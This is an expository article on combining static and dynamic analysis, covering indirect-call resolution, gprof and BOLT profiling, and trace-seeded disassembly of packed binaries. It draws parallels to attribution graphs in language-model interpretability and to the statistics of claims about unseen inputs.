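# Combining static and dynamic analysis in compiled programs and in language models: which findings hold beyond the inputs observed

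## Analysing programs and language models with and without running them

Static analysis and dynamic analysis are the two main ways of working out what a computer program does. Static analysis examines the program's code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program on some inputs and examines a record of what happened. Engineers use both to speed programs up, find bugs and reverse-engineer software whose source code they do not have. Language models can be analysed in the same two ways. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can be inspected without running it, but its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output, exist only when it runs on a prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, use both kinds of analysis.

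A static analysis can cover every possible input, but its results are usually imprecise. A dynamic analysis gives exact results for the runs it recorded, with no guarantee that they hold for any others. Ernst (2003), in *Static and dynamic analysis*, urged researchers to combine the two, and observed that some analyses of both kinds generalise from a subset of the possible executions. The main difficulty in combining them is telling which findings still hold on inputs that were not run.

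### Binaries, graphs and indirect calls

A binary is a file of machine instructions and data that a compiler has produced from source code for a processor to execute. Most of the names and types that made the source readable are gone. Data can also sit among the instructions, so telling the two apart takes work. Disassemblers turn the bytes back into readable instructions. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, tested nine open-source disassemblers on thousands of binaries.

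An analyst builds two graphs from the recovered instructions. The control-flow graph has a node for each basic block, a run of instructions that the processor always executes from top to bottom, and an edge for each possible jump from one block to another. The call graph is coarser, with a node for each function and an edge for each call from one function to another.

The edge for a direct call is easy to find because the instruction contains the address of the function it calls. An indirect call takes the address from a register or from memory while the program runs, so the target can't be read from the instruction alone. Programmers create indirect calls when they store functions in a table or pass one function to another. Many disassemblers use recursive descent, which starts at the program's entry point and follows the control flow, so they miss code reachable only through indirect calls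 they failed to resolve. Resolving indirect control flow exactly is undecidable in general, and Pang and colleagues found that recursive descent alone can miss 49.35% of the code on average. To find more of it, the tools also make guesses, for instance by searching for byte patterns that usually begin a function. This finds much more code, but the results are no longer guaranteed to be correct.

### A toy program with three handlers

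The problem appears in a small invented program that reads a file, picks one of three functions from a table, and calls it.

```
handlers = [view, save, repair]

k = 0
if file.command == "S":       k = 1
if file.tag == 0x7E11A9C3:    k = 2
handlers[k](file)

sort(file.records, compare)
```

The indirect call `handlers[k](file)` has three possible targets. The third, `repair`, runs only when a four-byte tag in the file has one particular value out of about 4.3 billion. The last line, which is unrelated to the handlers, passes a fourth function, `compare`, to a sorting routine.

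A simple static rule counts a function as a possible target if its address is taken, meaning that the address appears as a value somewhere in the program. On the toy program, the rule yields `view`, `save`, `repair` and `compare`. This is an over-approximation, because it includes every real target but also `compare`, which this call can never reach. *B-Side* (2024), which presents a tool for finding the system calls a binary can make, uses a version of the rule and describes the result as a "conservative overestimation". The tool shortens the list by counting only addresses taken in code reachable from the entry point, and repeats the search as newly found edges make more code reachable. That would not help here, since `compare` is reachable from the entry point. An analysis that tracked the range of `k` and read the table would get the exact answer, but this is harder in larger programs,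 where the table may be filled in at run time or the index may pass through a dozen other functions.

A static analysis is sound if it leaves out nothing that can happen when the program runs. Ernst says that analyses usually achieve this by being conservative, which means reporting a weaker property than the true one. For example, a conservative analysis of a function that returns the absolute value of its argument might report only that the result is never negative, or only that it is a number.

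Static analysis is not always sound, though. Pang and colleagues describe how Ghidra, a widely used reverse-engineering tool, resolves an indirect call by following constants to it within a single function, while another tool, angr, searches only the current basic block. Each method misses targets that come from outside the region it searches. The address-taken rule also depends on the disassembler having found the code or table in which the address appears.

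If we run the toy program on a thousand ordinary files and record the targets, the trace will almost certainly contain only `view` and `save`. This trace is an under-approximation. Every target in it is possible, because the program reached it, but `repair` is missing. If the static analysis is sound, recorded targets ⊆ possible targets ⊆ statically listed targets.

Longer runs narrow the gap but do not close it. In *ICALL-BENCH*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well AI systems recover indirect-call targets from 100 binaries compiled from 50 real programs. To get an answer key, they fuzzed each program (ran it on many automatically generated inputs) for 24 hours on a 96-core machine. They recorded 40,564 edges from call sites to targets but still describe the result as "only a lower bound on the true target set".

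Such a key shows that a tool is wrong if it omits a recorded target. It can't show whether a tool is wrong to list an unrecorded one, because the fuzzer may never have hit the right input. Yao and colleagues therefore added functions to the source code that no indirect call could reach, and counted a tool as mistaken if it listed one. They knew these targets were impossible from how they had built the program. The best of the five agents, running Claude Opus 5, made no detectable error on 81% of the binaries. This is an upper bound, because further recording could reveal more errors but wouldn't remove any already found.

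### The parts of a language model

A typical transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it in two steps. Attention first moves information between positions, using weights that determine how much each position takes from earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

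The obvious counterpart of a function in a program would be a neuron in an MLP, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore often replace neurons with features, which they obtain by training a transcoder. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it in two lines:

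z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the input to one MLP, and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of that MLP's output. The intermediate vector z is much longer than either, and training forces most of its entries to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, which reads from the residual stream along the matching row of W_enc and writes along the matching column of W_dec. The function f is simple and sets low values to zero. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature from the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes.

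*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of near-identical features that otherwise run from layer to layer.

### Building an attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph describes how the active features on one prompt contributed to one another and to the output. The construction goes as follows.

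1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, the denominators that its normalisation steps divide by, and the output of every MLP.
2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values.
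4. For each active feature, and for the top output tokens, compute how much every earlier feature, input token and error term contributed.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Step 3 is what makes step 4 well defined. In the intact model, a stronger source feature could change where later layers attend, and its effect on a target would then depend on everything else going on. With the patterns frozen, attention is a fixed weighted sum and normalisation is division by a constant. Everything between the output of one feature and the input of the next is linear, and contributions simply add up. The edge from source s to target t is

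A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, whether straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention. Suppose that one source has activation 3 and weight 0.5, a second has activation 2 and weight −0.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The target's input is then 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4, and the target is active if its threshold lies below that.

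The formula already combines static and dynamic analysis. The activation comes from running the model. The part of w that passes directly along the residual stream is a virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt and can be computed without running the model. However, many virtual weights are interference with no useful role. The part of w that passes through attention changes with the prompt.

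In one example, Hanna and Ameisen prompted Qwen-3 14B with "Someone who handles financial records is", after one completed example of the same form, and the model continued with "an". The graph contains features for *accountant*, a word the model has not yet produced. These feed into features that promote "a" or "an", which in turn raise the logit of "an". On this reading of the graph, the model represents the noun in advance and chooses the article to match it.

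### Why an edge is a hypothesis

The explanation describes a substitute for the model, which Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. It reproduces the original's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, but this is no evidence that the transcoders are accurate, because the error terms correct whatever they get wrong. Without the error terms and the freezing, the largest transcoder they trained for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. Even a transcoder with perfect reconstruction on its training data could compute the same outputs through different steps than the original model.

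Researchers therefore treat edges as hypotheses and test them by intervention, changing a feature's activation inside the original model and observing the effect. For the article task, Hanna and Ameisen set the planned-noun features to zero on prompts that the models had got right, and multiplied them by five on prompts they had got wrong. Zeroing made the correct article less likely and boosting made it more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. But the effects were almost entirely confined to prompts where the correct article was "an" rather than the more common "a", a limit that one graph would not have revealed.

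Across many edges, the influence computed from the graph agrees fairly well, but far from perfectly, with the effect measured in the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the computed influence of one feature on another with the real effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over further layers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar check on conversations, using the 40 strongest cross-layer edges of each graph. The predicted sign of the effect was nearly always right, but the correlation between its predicted and actual size fell as the conversations grew longer.

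The features are also partly a product of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. These copies recur across training runs. The remaining features vary more between runs and do not match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. An edge between two of these less stable features deserves more suspicion than an edge between two neuron copies.

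An attribution graph is weaker evidence than a call trace, even about the run it came from. A trace that logs every call shows which calls took place in that run and which did not. A missing edge in an attribution graph does not rule out an influence, because pruning may have removed the edge. The influence may also have worked by changing where the model attends, which the graph does not show because attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model looked back at that word. Their graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a response can depend on a feature being suppressed.

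### Four kinds of claim about unseen inputs

Four kinds of statements apply beyond the observed inputs, and they need quite different evidence. Let C be a connection, either a possible call from one place in a program to a function or an edge between two features in a language model.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | C is used on at least one input | One confirmed instance |
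| Exclusion | C is used on no input | A sound argument covering all inputs, or a check of every one |
| Frequency | C is used on a given share of inputs from a distribution D | Independent draws from D, with an error margin |
| Sufficiency | A given subgraph accounts for the behaviour on every input in a family F | A test with the rest of the system disabled, on all of F or with a proof for all of F |

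Existence claims are the easiest to establish. A single run that reaches `repair` shows that the edge exists for as long as the program is unchanged. Yao and colleagues replayed each recorded edge with the input that had produced it, which is about as strong as such evidence gets. In a language model, establishing existence requires an intervention on the original model as well as an edge in the graph. A static over-approximation cannot establish existence, because it lists `compare` alongside the real handlers.

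Runs can establish an exclusion, meaning that something never happens, only if they cover every input. As Ernst puts it, dynamic analysis "demonstrates the presence (not the absence) of errors". If the address-taken rule is sound for the toy program, however, it establishes that the handler call can never reach a function outside the list of four. A language model can be run on every input in a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues studied the addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, which gives only 10,000 prompts in a fixed format. A feature that is inactive on all 10,000 plays no active part in sums in that format, but this is not evidence about sums phrased in words. Exclusion in a network also requires a stated threshold, because almost every pair of features has some tiny connection.

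A claim about how often something happens needs a sample that represents the inputs the claim is about. Fuzzing is good for showing that a behavior can occur, but it is useless for measuring how often users would encounter it, because a fuzzer searches for unusual inputs. If `repair` ran on 5% of fuzzed files, that figure would depend on how the fuzzer generated them and could not be used to estimate how often `repair` runs on users' files.

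Sufficiency is the strongest of the four, and evidence from one input rarely establishes it. The toy program with `repair` removed handles every untagged file correctly but fails on tagged ones. In language models, sufficiency can fail even between prompts with the same completion, because different features may do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A subgraph taken from one of those prompts would lack features that the others rely on.

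The test also has to match the claim. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces the connections through which an artificial push on a model's activations changes its behaviour. It cautions that a graph of these connections can carry the push faithfully yet not be what produces the behaviour when no push is applied.

### What a count of zero allows

Suppose an analyst samples n prompts and never sees connection C in use. Exclusion is out of reach, but a frequency claim is available. Let p be the true share of inputs in the distribution on which C is used. If the draws are independent, the chance of missing C every time is

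(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 prompts the limit is about 0.3% (0.299% without the approximation). The 95% means that if C were used on more than 0.3% of inputs, at least 95% of samples of this size would include at least one of those inputs.

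Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is already used in AI safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful outputs on 520 prompts is still consistent with a true rate as high as 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the largest test suite in its review contains. Rarer events require many more tests. If the toy program's tags were random, an analyst would need roughly 13 billion files for a 95% chance of seeing `repair` run at least once.

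The formula applies to one connection that the analyst chose before looking. An analyst who checks a million possible connections and reports all the absent ones is more likely to be wrong about at least one. A crude correction divides the 5% among them, which raises the limit to ln(20 × 1,000,000)/n, or about 1.7% for 1,000 prompts. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem by bounding the probability of the most likely category that a sample has missed. Even if each missed connection is rare, the chance of encountering at least one of them can be high. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the total probability of all failure types not yet seen.

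Prompts can lack independence without this being obvious. A thousand prompts made by putting different names into one template are closer to a single independent draw than to a thousand. With attribution graphs, the count records only whether C appeared in a pruned graph of the replacement model, so the 3/n limit applies to how often C appears in such graphs. Applying the limit to the model itself requires separate evidence that the graphs would have shown C whenever the model used it.

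The limit holds only for the distribution the sample was drawn from. If a program never calls `repair` on a thousand files drawn at random from an office where files are never damaged, the analyst can conclude that fewer than 0.3% of that office's files trigger the call. At a data-recovery firm, where every incoming file might carry the tag, the same program could call `repair` every time.

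## gprof and BOLT: call graphs weighted by recorded calls

A profiler measures where a program spends its running time. In a large program, a list of times per function is of limited use because the functions at the top are often small shared ones, such as a string comparison routine, and the programmer needs to know which callers are responsible for the time. *gprof* (Graham, Kessler and McKusick, 1982) describes a profiler that passes each function's time up to its callers. To do this, it needs a call graph, which it builds partly from a recorded run and partly from the program's machine code.

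### Complete, static and dynamic call graphs

Graham and colleagues distinguish three call graphs, whose edges they call "arcs". The table applies their definitions to the toy program, assuming its code is in `main` and its input is an ordinary file.

| Graph | Contents | Calls in the toy program |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All functions and every call that could happen, including indirect ones | `main` to `view`, `save`, `repair` and `sort`; `sort` to `compare` |
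| Static | All functions, but only the calls whose instruction names the target | `main` to `sort` |
| Dynamic | The functions and calls that occurred in one run | `main` to `view` and `sort`; `sort` to `compare` |

The dynamic graph contains two calls that the static graph lacks, `main` to `view` and `sort` to `compare`, because both are indirect. gprof records each call at the start of the called function, so it doesn't matter how the caller obtained that function's address.

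gprof does not search for the complete graph. Graham and colleagues thought that data-flow analysis could determine it for a monolithic program, which was optimistic, since resolving indirect calls exactly is undecidable in general. For programs that load or modify code as they run, they accepted that it may never be determinable. A profiler can manage without it anyway, because a call that did not happen took no time.

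gprof merges the static and dynamic graphs. The result is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the possible calls. It lacks the toy program's possible call from `main` to `repair`, and in another program it might include an impossible call whose instruction is in code that no input reaches.

### From call counts to a profile

gprof works in five steps, of which the first two happen while the program runs.

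1. Count the calls. The compiler inserts a call to a monitoring routine at the start of every function. This routine reads two return addresses: its own, which lies in the function that has just started, and that function's, which identifies the call site. It then adds one to the counter for that arc.
2. Sample the time. Sixty times a second, the operating system notes which instruction is executing. The samples that fall within a function give its self time, the time spent on its own instructions.
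3. Scan the executable. gprof looks for call instructions that name their target. If the run did not use one of these arcs, gprof adds it to the graph with a count of zero.
4. Collapse the cycles. Where functions call one another in a loop, gprof merges them into a single node, since otherwise it would pass a function's time back to itself.
5. Pass the time upwards. Starting from the functions that call nothing, gprof divides each function's total time among its callers in proportion to how often they called it.

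The last step follows a formula that *gprof* gives as

T_r = S_r + Σ T_e × C_re / C_e

where T_r is the total time of function r and S_r is its self time. The sum runs over every function e that r calls, C_re is the number of calls from r to e, and C_e is the number of calls to e from all callers.

### What a zero-count arc is for

An arc with a count of zero has C_re = 0, so gprof propagates no time along it, but it can still change the result because it may complete a cycle in step 4. Suppose `parse_list` calls `parse_item`, which calls `parse_list` again only when one list contains another. On an input with no nested lists, the dynamic graph has no cycle, and gprof adds the time of `parse_item` to that of `parse_list`. On a nested input, the two functions form a cycle and gprof merges them, so the two profiles are hard to compare. The executable contains the call from `parse_item` to `parse_list`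 whether or not it runs. Adding that call as a zero-count arc puts both functions in the same cycle on both inputs.

Graham and colleagues say that this keeps the members of each cycle the same however the program runs, but that holds only for cycles made of direct calls. Spivey (2003) points out in *Fast, accurate call graph profiling* that indirect calls can create recursion that is not detectable in the program text. Such a cycle still appears in some profiles and not in others. Because of the static scan, gprof may also merge functions that never called each other in a loop during the run, and the profile then doesn't show which of them used the time. The scan is optional in the current version of gprof, which GNU maintains.

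Graham and colleagues print a sample entry for a function called EXAMPLE, with its callers listed above it and the functions it calls below. The entry includes an arc with a count of zero.

| Function | Self time (s) | Time from descendants (s) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALLER1 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 4/10 |
| CALLER2 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 6/10 |
| EXAMPLE | 0.50 | 3.00 | 10+4 |
| SUB1 (in a cycle) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 20/40 |
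| SUB2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1/5 |
| SUB3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0/5 |

The two callers made ten calls to EXAMPLE, which also called itself four times. CALLER1 made four of the ten, so gprof assigns it 40% of EXAMPLE's 0.50 seconds of self time and 40% of the 3.00 seconds that EXAMPLE inherited from the functions it calls. EXAMPLE made one of the five calls to SUB2, so it inherits a fifth of SUB2's time.

The 0/5 for SUB3 means that the program called SUB3 five times, but never from EXAMPLE. gprof lists SUB3 here because EXAMPLE contains an instruction that calls it. That instruction does not show whether the call can happen. The 3/n limit does not apply to the ten calls to EXAMPLE either, because they all come from one run.

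Some counts of zero are wrong even for the profiled run. If the programmer compiled a function without the monitoring code, gprof cannot count the calls to it. According to GNU's manual, the static scan can still find those calls, but gprof lists every call found this way with a count of zero, however many times the function ran.

Zero-count arcs also help programmers change unfamiliar code. In an example by Graham and colleagues, the functions CALC2 and CALC3 both print their results through FORMAT2, and a programmer wants to change only CALC2's output. The profile entry for FORMAT2 lists its callers, including those the test run did not exercise, so the programmer can see that editing FORMAT2 would also affect CALC3. Graham and colleagues say that the entry shows "all the potential calls" to the function. The method does not support this exclusion claim, because the entry would omit a caller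 that reaches FORMAT2 only through a function pointer and only on inputs that nobody profiled.

### The averaging assumption

gprof measures how much time each function takes and how many calls each arc carries, but it does not measure the time per arc. It fills the gap by assuming that every call to a function takes the same time.

Suppose that A and B each call `lookup` 100 times. A always looks up an item that is already in memory, which takes 1 millisecond, while B always looks up one that is on disk, which takes 99 milliseconds. The 200 calls take 10 seconds in total, and gprof attributes 5 seconds to each caller, although A's calls took 0.1 seconds and B's took 9.9. A programmer relying on the profile might remove A's calls expecting to save 5 seconds.

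The error can grow when someone uses the profile to predict another run. The average time of 50 milliseconds per call, which no actual call took, is correct only for the mix of callers in the recorded run. If A calls `lookup` 1,000 times and B calls it only 10 times on the next input, multiplying by the average gives 50.5 seconds, but the calls will take about 2 seconds.

Graham and colleagues admit that the assumption may hide call sites that always trigger a faster or slower case than the average. GNU's manual describes it as usually true enough, but far from true for some programs.

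Spivey measured errors of this kind in the GCC compiler. In the test run, one GCC function had two callers. One caller made 13 of the 76 calls (17%), but those calls took only 0.20 of the 7.62 seconds (2.6%). gprof's rule would have assigned that caller about 1.3 seconds. In a more extreme case, one caller of a sorting routine made 0.32% of the calls but accounted for 26% of the time, although Spivey cautions that these times were close to the noise level.

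To fix this, Spivey recorded time separately for each context, meaning the functions active at a given moment and the calls that link them. The GCC run made 61.2 million calls but needed only about 55,000 contexts, so their number stayed manageable. The slowdown was comparable to gprof's. Recording contexts removes the averaging error within a run, but gives no information about contexts that the run never entered. Other weights that average over contexts risk the same averaging error, including TWERA, which weights the connections between a language model's features by how strongly they are active together.

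### BOLT: rearranging a binary around its profile

gprof produces a report for a programmer to act on. BOLT, which Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, in *BOLT* (2019), developed at Facebook, uses a profile to rewrite the program automatically. It takes a finished binary and produces a faster one, mostly by changing where the code sits. A processor keeps recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a large program uses this space badly if its busiest code is scattered among code that rarely runs. BOLT moves the busy parts next to each other. In the Clang compiler, which has 55 MB of code, it packed them into about 6.7 MB.

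Intel processors keep a list of the last 32 branches taken. For the dynamic part of the method, a profiler samples this list while the program does its ordinary work, so engineers don't need a special build as they do for gprof. For the static part, BOLT disassembles the binary and reconstructs the control-flow graph of each function. It then attaches the sampled counts to the edges of these graphs. If it cannot reconstruct a function's graph with full confidence, it leaves the function unchanged.

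On processors without such a list, BOLT can still build a call graph from the direct calls in the binary, weighting each by the number of samples in the block that contains it. This graph leaves out indirect calls, as gprof's static graph does.

Panchenko and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 20.4% over compiler binaries already built with profile-guided and link-time optimisation. The highest figure is for Clang compiling a single source file; a full build of Clang ran 15.0% faster. Five programs from Facebook's data centres sped up by 5.1% on average. In the compiler tests, the profile came from building GCC, and the timed task was building Clang or some of its files. The gains therefore carried over to source code that the profiled run had not processed, though the two tasks were similar.

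BOLT avoids one form of the averaging problem. Panchenko and colleagues give the example of a function `foo` that tests whether its argument is positive. `bar` always passes a positive number and `baz` always passes a negative one. Compilers often inline small functions, pasting a copy into each caller. If a tool maps the branch counts back to the source code, where `foo` appears only once, the test seems to go each way half the time, which doesn't show how to arrange either copy. BOLT works on the binary, where each copy has its own counts. If the compiler did not inline `foo`, there is only one copy, and BOLT also has only the average.

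Even a heavy workload exercises only a small part of a large program. Beránek (2025) posted logs in *Optimize basic block loops to avoid n^2 loop* of BOLT processing two libraries used to build Rust programs. In LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust relies on, only 14,891 of 127,004 functions (11.7%) had any profile. In the Rust compiler's own library, 19.1% did.

BOLT must keep functions that have no profile, because they could still run. It uses the control-flow graph instead to identify unreachable code that it can delete. On the LLVM library, its pass for removing unreachable code deleted four basic blocks, totaling 166 bytes.

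### Indirect-call promotion

Indirect calls made up about 26% of the calls in the LLVM profile and 50% in the Rust compiler's. They can be slow, because the processor has to guess the target before it has computed the address, and a wrong guess wastes work. They also prevent inlining. BOLT has an optional pass called indirect-call promotion that uses the profile to turn the most common case into a direct call. Beránek's runs did not use it. Its source file, LLVM's *bolt/Passes/IndirectCallPromotion.cpp*, sets out the procedure:

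1. List the targets recorded at a call site, with the most frequent first.
2. Accept a target if it received at least 30% of the site's calls and at least half of the calls left over after the targets accepted before it. Stop at the first target that fails. Under these default thresholds, at most two targets can pass.
3. For each accepted target, insert a comparison between its address and the address that the program has just computed. If they match, call the target directly.
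4. If nothing matches, make the original indirect call.

Suppose that engineers profile the toy program on 1,000 ordinary files, and that it calls `view` on 800 of them and `save` on the other 200. `view` passes both thresholds. `save` fails, because it received only 20% of the calls. The line `handlers[k](file)` then becomes:

```
target = handlers[k]
if target == view:
    view(file)
else:
    target(file)
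```

The new program handles a tagged file correctly even though no recorded run called `repair`. The computed address is that of `repair`, so the comparison with `view` fails and the program makes the indirect call that the original program would have made. Tools that rebuild a program from its traces need a similar fallback for code that no trace reached.

This argument covers every input. If the computed address equals that of `view`, calling `view` directly has the same effect; otherwise, the original call takes place. This holds even if the profile is incomplete or unrepresentative. The profile supports only the claim that `view` is the usual target, which BOLT uses to choose between programs that compute the same results. At the data-recovery firm where every file carries the tag, the comparison would fail every time and add a little unnecessary work, but the output would still be correct.

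The guarantee depends on the static analysis. BOLT must have identified the call correctly, and the inserted code must not disturb anything the program needs later. A comparison overwrites the processor's flags, which hold the results of earlier operations. When BOLT applies the same technique to a jump through a table, it first checks whether later code still needs the flags, and leaves the jump unchanged if the flags are needed or the check is inconclusive.

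*Add indirect call promotion support* (Moksyakov, 2026) describes a similar restriction for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture. BOLT cannot always determine whether an indirect branch on AArch64 belongs to a jump table or is an indirect call, so it skips functions that contain such a branch. Moksyakov recommends not promoting these branches until BOLT supports jump tables on AArch64.

A program optimised with a profile can run slower than one compiled without a profile if its inputs change, because the compiler has favoured paths that the new inputs do not take. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found this in some cases when testing Clang's profile-guided optimisation, which also uses recorded counts to arrange code. The experiment used artificial programs whose input bits determine the path of execution, and changed more and more of those bits after collecting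 the profile.

Because errors in the profile cannot affect the program's output, engineers can also use profiles they know are partly wrong. At a company that releases software often, the profile usually comes from an older version of the program, and many of its counts no longer match the new binary. Ayupov, Panchenko and Pupyrev (2024), in *Stale Profile Matching*, added a method to BOLT for reusing these counts. It recovers up to 80% of the maximum speed-up, even when most of the profile is out of date and BOLT would otherwise have discarded it. If the method assigns a count to the wrong block, BOLT may place that block poorly, but the program still computes the same result.

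## IterDisasm and BinRec: finding code from execution traces

When BOLT cannot reconstruct a function, it can leave that function unchanged because the original instructions are in the file. But many programs do not store their main code in readable form. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine, the unpacking stub, which restores the code in memory when the program runs. Malware authors use packing to get past static analysis, and makers of legitimate software use it to protect intellectual property (*PackHero*, 2025). To recover packed code, engineers combine static disassembly with a record of the program running.

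### Why a static disassembler misses packed code

If someone packs the toy program, the file contains the stub and a block of scrambled bytes. A recursive-descent disassembler starts at the entry point, reads the stub, and reaches a jump into the scrambled block. The bytes there are still data. The stub turns them into instructions only when the program runs, so the file has no code for `view`, `save`, `repair` or `compare` that the disassembler could find.

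The unpacking routine can be very short. *CoDisasm* (Bonfante, Fernandez and colleagues, 2015) shows a decryption loop from the packer tELock. The loop goes through about 7,600 bytes, and for each one it rotates the bits by five places, adds part of a counter, combines the result with a constant and adds one. The program then jumps to the start of the decrypted block. An analyst could copy this loop and apply it to the file without running the program. But tELock works in 18 stages, and the code of a later stage becomes readable only after earlier ones have run.

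Some programs also overwrite code that has already run. Roundy and Miller's *Hybrid Analysis and Control of Malware* (2010) points out that unpacking makes a static analysis incomplete, while overwriting also makes it invalid, because the analysis then describes instructions that are no longer there.

### Seeding a disassembler with a trace

Trace seeding runs the program to get past the unpacking, then extends the results with static analysis. The general method has five steps.

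1. Run the program under a monitoring tool.
2. Record the basic blocks that it executes and copy the memory that contains the unpacked code.
3. Give the static disassembler the recorded addresses as starting points in that memory.
4. Let it follow the code from there, including branches that the run did not take.
5. Repeat when execution reaches code that the disassembler has not yet analysed.

The software-analysis company GrammaTech has released two open-source tools for finding code from execution traces. The company's *Tbdisasm* describes the first, which records executed blocks, the control flow between them, code generated at run time, and memory dumps of unpacked payloads. The second, IterDisasm, iteratively passes this information to a static disassembler, DDisasm.

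If the packed toy program runs on an ordinary file and calls `view`, the trace contains the main code and `view`, while the copy of memory contains the whole program. Starting from the main code, the disassembler follows both outcomes of the test on `file.tag`, so it finds the instruction that sets `k` to 2, which the run skipped. It cannot follow the indirect call to `repair` in the same way, but it might still find `repair` by other means, such as treating the addresses in the handler table as code. GrammaTech explains that DDisasm first decodes a superset of the possible instructions and then works out which of them are code, so it does not rely on following control flow alone.

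Roundy and Miller's tool, SD-Dyninst, alternates between static and dynamic analysis during a single run. It analyses as much code as it can before the program starts, then places monitoring code where static analysis failed, such as at indirect calls and jumps into memory that is still empty. When execution reaches one of these places, SD-Dyninst pauses the program, analyses the new code, and resumes the program. The analyst therefore sees malicious code before it runs and can disable it.

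This also means that SD-Dyninst monitors few locations. It monitored 6 for a program packed with UPX, a common packer. Roundy and Miller estimated that Renovo, an earlier unpacking tool that watches every control transfer and memory write, would monitor 2,278. To detect overwriting, SD-Dyninst makes memory pages that contain analysed code read-only, so the first attempt to write to such a page raises an exception. SD-Dyninst then lets the program finish writing and analyses the changed code.

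Roundy and Miller ran SD-Dyninst on 200 malware samples and found that 33% of the malicious code it analysed was not in the execution trace. They stopped each sample when it first tried to use the network, when it exited, or after 30 minutes, so longer runs might have executed some of that code.

The unexecuted third is also less certain to be real code. SD-Dyninst treats both outcomes of a conditional branch as leading to instructions, and an obfuscator can exploit this by adding a branch that the program never takes and putting junk bytes at its target. A block found only by following an untaken branch is therefore not confirmed as code until a run reaches it.

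### How much GrammaTech's test shows

GrammaTech tested IterDisasm on 815 binaries from 25 families of packers.

| Method | Samples counted | Original payload located |
|---|---|---|
| IterDisasm | Those that ran successfully | 81.8% |
| IterDisasm | All 815 | 62.3% |
| Static disassembly alone | All 815 | 6.0% |

The fair comparison is between 62.3% and 6.0%, because both figures cover all the samples, and it still shows about a tenfold improvement. Together, the two IterDisasm figures imply that at least 23% of the samples did not run successfully, and a trace-based method can do little with those.

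"Located" means only that the tool found the payload, the program that the packer had hidden. GrammaTech's announcement does not include the share of each payload's instructions that IterDisasm recovered, so a located payload could still lack whole functions. This is likely with some packers. Bonfante and colleagues describe one, ACProtect, that mixes its own code with the original program's and unpacks library calls only when the program needs them, so no single copy of memory would contain everything.

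The percentages also depend on which packers were tested. Roundy and Miller wrote in 2010 that most new packed malware used custom packing techniques, so a success rate on 25 known families may not carry over to those.

### Code that a run never unpacks

Because code can appear and disappear during a run, Bonfante and colleagues copy memory several times. They call their method concatic disassembly, from "concrete" and "static", and divide a run into waves. Each memory address m has a write level W(m), which starts at 0, and the program has an execution level X, which starts at 1. Whenever the program executes an instruction at address a, the tool updates the execution level:

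X ← max(X, W(a) + 1)

It then assigns write level X to every address the instruction wrote to. In the packed toy program, the stub runs at level 1, so the bytes it decrypts get write level 1. When the program jumps to those bytes, X rises to 2 and a new wave begins. The tool copies memory at that moment and disassembles the copy, starting from the addresses the program executes during the wave.

Bonfante and colleagues tested this on a small Windows program, `hostname.exe`, which they packed with 28 different packers. Since they knew the original code, they could search for it by hand in the output. They report finding it in all but three cases, sometimes in small pieces. One packer produced 635 waves. Another, Setisoft, detected the monitoring tool and did not run the program.

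They describe the disassembly of each wave as an under-approximation of its code. Their example of what a single trace can miss is malware that checks the date and unpacks its payload only on Friday the 13th. On any other day, static analysis can follow the untaken branch as far as the unpacking routine, but the payload is still encrypted. `repair` is easier to find because the packed toy program restores it in memory on every run, even if the program never calls the function.

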